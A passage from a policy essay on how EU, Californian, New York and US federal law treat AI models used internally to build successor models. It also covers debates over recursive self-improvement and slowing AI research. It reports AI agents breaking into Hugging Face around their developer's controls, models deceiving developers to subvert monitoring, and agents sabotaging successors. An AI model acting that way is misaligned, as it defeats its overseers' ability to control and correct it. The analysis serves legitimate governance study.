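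The Act may cover A despite the recital, depending on how the company trained it. According to the law firm summary Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat any further training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle rather than as a new model. A would belong to a lifecycle the Act already covers if the company had made it by further training a model it sold in Europe last autumn, but not if the company had trained A from scratch. Two companies could therefore use equally capable models for the same research, and only one of them would have clear duties.

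The Code also covers a model headed for the market more fully than one that is never placed on it. When a signatory places a model on the market, it has to produce a detailed Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. In the example, European regulators would learn in September that B had helped build C over the summer, a fact the imaginary regulator missed.

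Regulators would get no such report on model A if the company never released it. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. The Code's duty to report serious incidents applies throughout the lifecycle, but again only to models within the Act's scope. An internal-only prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face may fall outside that scope.

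### California's duties on internal use

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) imposes some duties that don't depend on whether a company deploys its model. The law does require a transparency report for newly deployed models, but it defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a company that uses a frontier model only in-house doesn't have to publish one.

Those duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft.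 The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

By spring, California should therefore have a confidential summary of the risks the company sees in A. Later summaries should cover B's summer work on C. In September the public gets a transparency report on B.

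The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how closely it connects to other systems or how far the company relies on it. The use of A probably isn't extensive in the first week of February, if three engineers are trying it out, and surely is by May, after A has filtered the pretraining text for a new model, but the law doesn't set the point in between when the review becomes due.

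The vagueness of "extensively" is a limited problem because the word qualifies only that one review. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries apply however little the company uses the model. Still, the vagueness is unfortunate because the review is supposed to happen while the company is deciding whether to expand the model's use, when the review could still prevent harm.

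The revenue test creates a less obvious gap, because it ties California's duties on internal use to a company's overall sales rather than sales of the model in question, and a company with a capable model may sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which plans no interim products, could train a frontier model and use it for research for years without becoming a "large" developer, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and follow the law's whistleblower protections, but it wouldn't have to write a framework or send summaries.

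The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model has to help create or release a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition explicitly includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it can apply before release. But a company doesn't have to tell the state that its research has doubled in speed unless it thinks the speedup could contribute to such an incident. The definition also doesn't cover a company that gains too much power while its AI works as intended.

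### What California requires after an accident

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer must also state in the report whether the incident involved internal use.

Few incidents from 2026 seem to qualify. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is a disaster of the size just described. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. On the public facts, the Hugging Face break-in caused no injuries and far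 less than $1 billion in damage. It is far from clear whether OpenAI had to report it as deception, which would depend on what the agents did to get around its controls.

An earlier version of the bill would have covered more incidents, but lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. A wider definition would not have made Anthropic report its breaches sooner, because the deadline runs from the day of discovery, which came about three months after the first breach.

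Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The penalty also applies when a large developer breaks its own framework. If a company promised in its framework to stop using any model that could disable its monitoring, and then kept using one, the attorney general could sue. But SB 53 doesn't require a company to make that promise, and it gives no official the power to order the company to stop using A.

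California's SB 1047 came much closer to a stop power. It would have barred developers from using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Having A write B's training code goes beyond training and evaluating A, so the ban could have applied in February. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also left out SB 1047's annual third-party audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Lawmakers had already drafted a ban on dangerous internal use, so its absence reflects a political choice.

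### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

An early version of New York's RAISE Act barred developers from deploying frontier models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers later replaced much of the text with California's wording. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date.

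The amendment also added the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer that wants a different schedule must agree it with the regulator in New York but can choose its own in California. Kwon and Casper list other differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days. It also requires large developers to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The state will therefore have a list of developers, which California lacks, but not a list of their internal models. New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protection.

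The law might not cover A if the company kept it outside New York. Kwon and Casper quote wording that covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so a single team using A in Manhattan would seem to be enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. On that description, the law would cover a large developer because of the models it sells there, but the state would still have to decide whether the developer's duties extend to a model that never leaves California.

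Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028. An auditor could check some of what a company tells the state, if the audit covers models the company hasn't released.

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Department of Energy could ask any covered developer for its code, training data and model parameters, whether or not the developer had released anything, according to Kwon and Casper. The bill would also prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying. But it defines deployment as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer", so the prohibition would not apply to a model that stayed inside the company. The duty to hand over information might not apply to such a model either, because the bill covers only AI developed for use in interstate or foreign commerce, though Kwon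 and Casper think internal research would arguably qualify.

### Have later changes closed the gaps?

Kwon and Casper's first complaint, in January 2026, was that these laws leave their scope unclear. Changes since then have helped a little. New York's amendment writes duties on internal use into the law and gives a new office the power to make rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office could define "extensively". California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the law lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for review. The European Commission's test of whether an internal process is essential gives companies some guidance, but Pistillo still considered the question open in May 2026.

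Their second complaint was that companies usually test a product at a particular moment, but an internal model can change every week. Suppose a company assesses a model in January. In February it trains the model on the company's own code, in March it lets the model launch experiments, and in April it connects the model to other agents. Each change may look minor, but by May the model is much more capable than the one assessed in January.

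The EU's Code deals with changes to a model better than the American laws do. It ties new assessments to changes in computing power or in what a model can do with its tools, and it lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that should lead to an updated Model Report. The provider still decides whether a change is big enough to undermine its earlier safety case, so it could make a long series of small changes without a new assessment.

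Under SB 53, a company must explain how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper treat this as a partial answer to the timing problem. But those disclosures are the transparency reports on deployed models, so only the quarterly summaries apply to A. The law does count computing power used for later training towards the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a company can't keep a model below it just by training in stages.

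Three months between summaries may also be too long. Pistillo cites METR's finding that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones, so a summary could easily arrive after a model's release. In the example, B is ready five months after A, so the state would receive at least one summary in between. But if AI research sped up until a new generation took ten weeks, a model could be trained, used and replaced between two summaries.

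### How visible model A is under each law

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What starts the duty | What the company reports, and to whom | Can anyone stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguably, if the company puts the model into an internal system in the EU; unclear for purely internal research | Putting a system into service; market placement for a Model Report | Notice of a systemic-risk model and serious incidents to EU authorities; a detailed Model Report at market placement | A signatory must hold back if it judges the risk unacceptable; the Commission can fine companies for breaches |
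| California SB 53 | Yes, for developers with revenues above $500 million | Internal use, with a further review before "extensive" use | Risk summaries every three months and incidents within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | No official can order a halt; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, on much the same terms, but its reach outside the state is unclear | As in California, plus a filing before developing or operating a model in the state | Risk summaries every three months and incidents within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The internal-use duties it shares with California include no power to order a halt |
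| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed | Probably for information duties; not for the ban | A request for information; release outside the developer's custody for the ban | Code, training data and parameters on request, to the Department of Energy | Only release, not internal use |

California's law requires companies with large revenues to consider what A could do in-house and to send the state a summary of their conclusions, so for them it is wrong to call internal use "invisible to product regulation". The state may not be able to check those conclusions, but that is a separate problem. The phrase is more accurate for companies with little revenue, and for the speed of research, which even a large developer can leave out of its summaries if it sees no link to a catastrophe. New York will be in roughly the same position from January, except that it will know which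 companies to ask.

In the EU, the phrase fits some internal models much better than others. Regulators should eventually learn what model B did during the summer, because the company sells it in September. They may never hear about model A if the company trained it from scratch, used it only for research and never sold it. It would take a court ruling or clearer legislation to settle whether they should hear about it.

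Under the federal bill, any official who knew to ask for A could see it. The Department of Energy could hold a copy of A's parameters and conclude that A was dangerous, but it would still have no ban to apply if the company kept using A.

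## The case that AI-assisted AI research is ordinary technical progress

The gaps in the law on internal use matter less if that use is nothing new. People have long used existing tools to build better ones, usually without special rules. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a careful version of this argument in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. Ball works at OpenAI, which has a stake in the question, but he says he writes only for himself.

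Ball's essay appeared a week after METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Some prominent people in AI safety wrote that the finding made them feel physically ill. Ball thinks that people with their worldview have been right about a great deal, so he doesn't dismiss the reaction. But he worries that this reaction will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger. He compares this to the climate movement, which in his view went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use and economic growth.

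### Weak and strong recursion

Ball calls recursion "weak" when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys. Railways carried the materials for building more railways, and programmers use software to write software. AI has played this role in its own development for years. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, for example, it reported that researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release.

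Recursion is "strong" when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball knows of no historical example. Even humans don't qualify, because each generation leaves the next with more knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children. He calls ordinary recursion "weak" only by comparison, and considers it one of the most powerful forces in the history of technology.

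When model A helps build model B, the recursion is weak as long as people decide what B should be and how to build it. It would be strong if A made those decisions and ran the project itself. Ball opposes strong recursion without real human oversight and wants laws against it worldwide. He disagrees with advocates of broader limits about everything short of strong recursion.

Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, used a similar comparison in August 2026 but drew a different lesson from it. According to 鲍's Chinese news report *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, Sekhon likened using AI to design parts of other models to using steam engines to build the next steam engines. He agreed that AI was still far from redesigning itself, but called the current practice a precursor to that. The historical examples can't rule this out, because better AI models can take over more of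 the planning, which better iron never did.

### Why Ball thinks people are still in charge

METR studied how fast models were improving on "well-specified tasks". Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify such tasks, working towards goals that managers and executives have chosen. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in METR's study or in the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

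The phrase doesn't really support that conclusion. It describes the tasks on which METR compared the models, and gives little information about who directed the research that produced those models. Even if another AI had designed a model alone, people could still write every question used to test it.

METR provides better evidence for Ball's view. It found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the speedup came from their use of AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, so its findings support Ball's description of October 2026 better than they support a forecast.

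An experiment from the summer of 2026 also suggests that people still have to direct the research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes how researchers gave AI agents the questions behind several unpublished papers, then asked the people who had written the papers to grade the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed, and they made poor use of feedback. Salvaggio connects this to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics, but no program can easily check whether a research question is worth asking. A model can therefore improve quickly on tests without becoming much better at running a research project. The experiment couldn't show how Anthropic's newer, unreleased models would have done.

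John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes a historical case for the same view. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, he points out that people have for years used AI models to write code for the systems that create the next generation. Researchers such as OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy have also tried getting models to train and improve other AI systems, which Thickstun says brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, replies in the same article that companies are now much closer to such leaps. He adds that research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI works much faster than people. If he is right, the history of AI assistance is a poor guide to what happens once people are no longer the slowest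 part of the process.

### Does money limit the process?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the speedup. Ball replies that companies also need inference compute, the computing power used to run models after training. Models that write code, design experiments and generate training data all run on it, and every frontier developer has expanded it enormously. On this view, AI can speed up research only as far as a company can pay to run it.

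That limit may be a long way off. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. This spending depends partly on hopes of strong recursion. 鲍 reports that Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the core investment logic behind the industry's spending, and admitted that AI revenue didn't yet support that spending. The money might run out sooner if investors lost faith in self-improvement, but they might well provide more if research kept getting faster.

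Ball also mentions colleagues who doubted METR's study, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking in a personal capacity. Some complained that the public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because Anthropic had redacted so much of it, and some pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing faster than its models' capabilities. If that spending explains most of the speedup, AI accounts for less of it.

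Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The redactions are a problem for Ball too, because outsiders who can't confirm how much AI contributed also can't confirm how much of the research people directed.

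### What restrictions would cost

Ball thinks a ban on using AI to improve AI would seriously damage AI safety. Every frontier developer plans to use increasingly capable models to monitor agents, defend its own networks and do safety research, including work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He writes that without AI's help, making AI safe would be much harder and perhaps impossible. A ban could prevent work like Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem.

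Lawmakers could try to exempt safety research, but Ball notes that interpretability and alignment research can also make models more capable. An inspector might struggle to tell which purpose an experiment served.

OpenAI also argues that an automated AI researcher could be an automated safety researcher, but its statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times acknowledges that it can't assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities. Even if safety work did keep pace and both doubled in speed, governments and everyone else outside the companies would have half as long to prepare for each new model.

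Ball also says that better synthetic biology could transform medicine and that better chemical design could produce new materials. When an AI system finds a flaw in software, he argues, the flaw already existed, and hostile governments may already know about it.

These benefits count more heavily against a ban on AI in medicine than against a limit on using AI to build AI. The narrower rule would delay better models, and patients could die because of the delay, but drug companies could still use any existing model to search for treatments. The argument about software flaws is also incomplete, because attackers can't use a flaw that nobody has found, and finding it helps defenders only if they can fix it before someone else exploits it.

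### The rules Ball accepts

Ball would still require the largest AI companies to have outside evaluators inside their development teams and to maintain rigorous cybersecurity. These companies would also have to be open about their safety practices, undergo audits of whether they follow them, and disclose worrying cases of misalignment or loss of control, even when nobody was harmed. That last duty would go beyond California's SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident seems to exclude most of the incidents of 2026.

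All of these measures can apply before a model becomes a product. An evaluator could examine model A in February, and the company could be required to report an incident involving A even if it never sold the model. Someone can therefore accept Ball's argument that AI-assisted research is ordinary and still reject the idea that regulation should begin at release.

Ball had been more doubtful about regulation in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published on 12 February 2026. He wrote that the public relied mostly on faith in the companies, with no security standards for frontier models and no required tests for AI systems that other AI systems had engineered. But he opposed imposing such standards "at this time". He doubted policymakers could design any of them well, and thought trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also expected more advanced AI to change what standards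 could achieve and what people would want from them.

He did support audits in February. California and New York let companies write their own safety plans, which he considered partly a strength because nobody yet knew the best safeguards. His main complaint was that nobody checked whether companies followed the plans. He compared this to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Private auditors under public oversight solve this problem for financial accounts. He estimated, using Codex, that audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average.

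Much of the November list fits that earlier position, since evaluators, incident reports and audits give outsiders information but leave companies to decide how to train their models. The clearest change is on cybersecurity. In February, Ball didn't want cybersecurity standards yet, but in November he wanted to require companies to maintain rigorous security. He doesn't say who would decide what counts as rigorous. His proposed laws on human control would also require somebody to define control. It isn't obvious why policymakers could write that definition in November if they couldn't write a good testing standard in February.

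### Dangers that don't depend on strong recursion

Ball concedes that weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than ever before. He also accepts that this could make the best systems significantly more dangerous, including in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. Even in the more cautious of the two extreme scenarios in his February essay, noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months.

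METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic on a similar point in May, finding that the company's February risk report had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Acceleration and autonomy are separate questions. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts, on current evidence, that even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress. Conversely, research could move too fast for anyone outside the company to respond even if people directed every stage of it.

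Theft of a model, sabotage by an agent and a power grab by executives could all happen while people still directed the research. Evaluators and security rules could help with all three, though an evaluator who reports only to those executives would be of little use.

Faster research can also weaken human control without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a research lead spends 40 hours a week reviewing ten proposed experiments, four hours on each. If AI agents produce a hundred proposals a week, the lead has only 24 minutes for each, even though the company still requires human approval. Ball insists that people must stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and weak recursion could fail that test well before it became strong recursion.

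### Could a regulator tell when weak becomes strong?

Mathur reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credits recursive self-improvement for his company's recent gains while promising to keep human oversight. He therefore seems to mean what Ball calls weak recursion. A regulator would thus learn little from a company's own label and would have to look at how the work is done.

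A change from weak to strong might also have no obvious date. Model A might first write code to order, then propose experiments for staff to approve, and later choose whole lines of research while a manager signs off on a weekly list. A regulator could ask how often people reject or change the AI's proposals, but a low rate might mean that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them properly. The regulator could also ask the people who approve the work to explain their decisions.

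Another sign would be a change in who decides what counts as a better model. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, suggests in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) that each new AI might refine the definition of "better" for the next, so later generations could end up very different from the first. In Anthropic's April experiment, people wrote the scoring rule. If agents began rewriting such rules without meaningful review, that would be good evidence that people were losing control of the direction of research, even if they still approved every large training run.

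Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it said a speedup of more than a factor of two was plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, which had access to the private version, judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. That threshold concerns speed, so a company could cross it through weak recursion alone. Judging autonomy would take different evidence, most of it in the company's internal records. A regulator therefore can't apply Ball's distinction without something like the evaluators and audits he recommends.

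There may not be much time to work out the test. Elon Musk said in March that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60% chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. Zittrain distrusts anyone with a firm timetable, and Musk and Clark both work for companies that benefit from high expectations. But if either is roughly right, a law written only for weak recursion could be out of date soon after it took effect.

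## The case for slowing or limiting the automation of AI research

Ball would ban AI from planning and building its own successor without real human oversight, but would let faster, human-directed research continue. Many people want governments or companies to do more, but they want different things. Some want governments to build the means to slow AI research in case they need to. Others want companies to slow down now. Others want to ensure that AI never designs its own successors without human control, even if it gains that ability slowly.

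Each of these demands would affect model A differently. If governments only prepared to slow research, A would start work on model B in February as planned. If companies slowed down, A might start later, or B's training might wait for better safeguards. If the law only required human control, A could do much of the work, as long as people decided what B should be and could stop the project.

News coverage often conflates calls for tools to control the pace of AI research with calls to slow it down. In July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to help develop such tools, and CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a request to slow down.

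### Preparing to slow down

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, along with the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah.

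The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter argues that no company or country can slow development alone.

OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to slow it. thezvi adds that if nobody prepares beforehand, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The tools would take time to build, so this is a good argument for preparing them even if runaway progress is unlikely, though someone would still have to decide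 when to use them.

### Slowing down now

By September, Amodei wanted companies to start slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that Amodei thought the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

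METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which gives his claim about speed some outside support. The botnet forecast is much more speculative.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack networks, so researchers can now study such behaviour. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

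He proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
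3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for the AI industry to slow down. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That could protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would not slow one model's work on developing another, and outsiders would learn even less about that work.

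### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's later proposal, outlined on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), deals with internal research directly. The proposed US legislation would set a "speed limit" on the use of AI to build AI. It would also require risk assessments, independent tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. More generally, it would pace the frontier, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes as requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

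The proposed speed limit would bar a new frontier model for 60 to 90 days from helping to improve later models, so that people had time to study it before it started shaping its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend this period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the difference between 14 days and 60 is a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up with their rivals.

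If each model took three months to train and then immediately started training the next, a 14-day wait before it could start would stretch each generation to about three and a half months, and a 90-day wait to about six. The real delay would probably be smaller, because an older model could keep working on the successor during the wait. A company could also keep improving a model it already used, so lawmakers would have to decide how much further training makes a model new.

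Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Even if the waits limited how often new models joined the research, each new model could still be a much bigger improvement than the last.

### Keeping people in control of successor design

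Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has a more basic objection. In the Los Angeles Times, he calls the pursuit of autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" and says that Anthropic's own charts show its research getting closer to full autonomy. He fears that companies might succeed. If he is right, slowing down isn't enough, because a company could still build the same system a year later.

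Several people who disagree with Aguirre about much else, including Ball, share some of his concern. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to achieve it safely, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. But OpenAI still considers the goal worth pursuing.

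The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Under a rule on human control alone, a company could still build AI that surpasses those capabilities if people directed the work.

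### The argument that progress could explode

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for government action. Its 22 authors include Clark of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and think it could automate all of it. Such automation might set off an intelligence explosion, which they define as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

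Chan and colleagues focus on better software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. A developer could also run millions of AI researchers at once. OpenAI alone can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI researchers would cost no more to run than current models.

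More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas run out. Whether AI progress speeds up despite this depends on r, the "returns to research effort". If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds enough research labour to make the next one come sooner, while progress slows down if r is below 1. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9.

They illustrate this with an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. With average values from the same research, each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, so the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the old pace would take about five weeks.

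This calculation starts only once AI does all the research. It also assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows progress.

The authors call the evidence preliminary and mixed. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for r includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from a period when computing power grew rapidly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. The authors know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and they say the productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion. They don't estimate the probability of one.

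They argue for preparing anyway because the harm could be so large. Dangers could arrive faster than defences. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. People who no longer do the research could lose the expertise to notice an AI system sabotaging its successor. A country with a modest lead in military research could turn it into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to attack first.

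The authors acknowledge that things could go better. AI might surpass people in a few fields long before it does so generally, or it might speed up safety research too. Even a superhuman system might have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains.

### What the authors want governments to do

They recommend that governments find out what is happening inside companies, develop ways to steer and limit it, and prepare for the consequences. They present most of the specific measures as options for governments to consider. The right-hand column shows how each group of measures applies to model A.

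| Aim | Measures | What could change for model A |
|---|---|---|
| See how automated research has become | Standard company reports to governments and auditors on what limits progress, how much research AI does, how fast models improve, how people oversee them and what goes wrong; funding for independent measurement; outside evaluation before internal deployment, or auditors or supervisors embedded in some companies | Officials know about A in February, and somebody may test it first |
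| Control the pace | Conditions for continued development or deployment, such as good monitoring, wider consultation or a cap on capability gains in a given period; tools to verify agreements; oversight of data centres, with ways to pause particular research jobs; isolated networks for some tests and deployments | A may have to wait, stop or work offline |
| Steer the direction | Tax incentives, computing power, purchase commitments and prizes for safety research and beneficial uses, where the market provides too little | A may do more safety research |
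| Avoid conflict between countries | Incident sharing and norms for reporting early warnings; agreements against destabilising AI and research on verifying them; clear policies on whether and how to deter another actor's scale-up; war games | Limits on A may depend on limits abroad |
| Prepare society | AI tools to help governments respond; emergency plans; legal limits on governments' own use of AI; access to AI for citizens and civil society so that they can detect and contest abuse; defences against misuse, such as medical countermeasures | A works as before while others get ready |

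Of the proposed measures, only those on pace would clearly slow research, so someone who opposes a slowdown could support most of the others. Under the proposal, the strongest reporting and auditing rules would apply to companies whose AI is especially good at AI research. These rules could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which may have too little revenue to count as a large developer under California law.

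They also warn that governments could abuse powers over the pace of research, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes a related objection to Amodei's November plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it. He also expects that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. Expensive paperwork does carry that risk, but a waiting period on new frontier models would mainly delay the companies already in the lead.

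### If one side slows down alone

The main objection to slowing down is competition. The newsletter writer Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". On this view, a country that slows its own research may hand the lead to a rival that cares less about safety.

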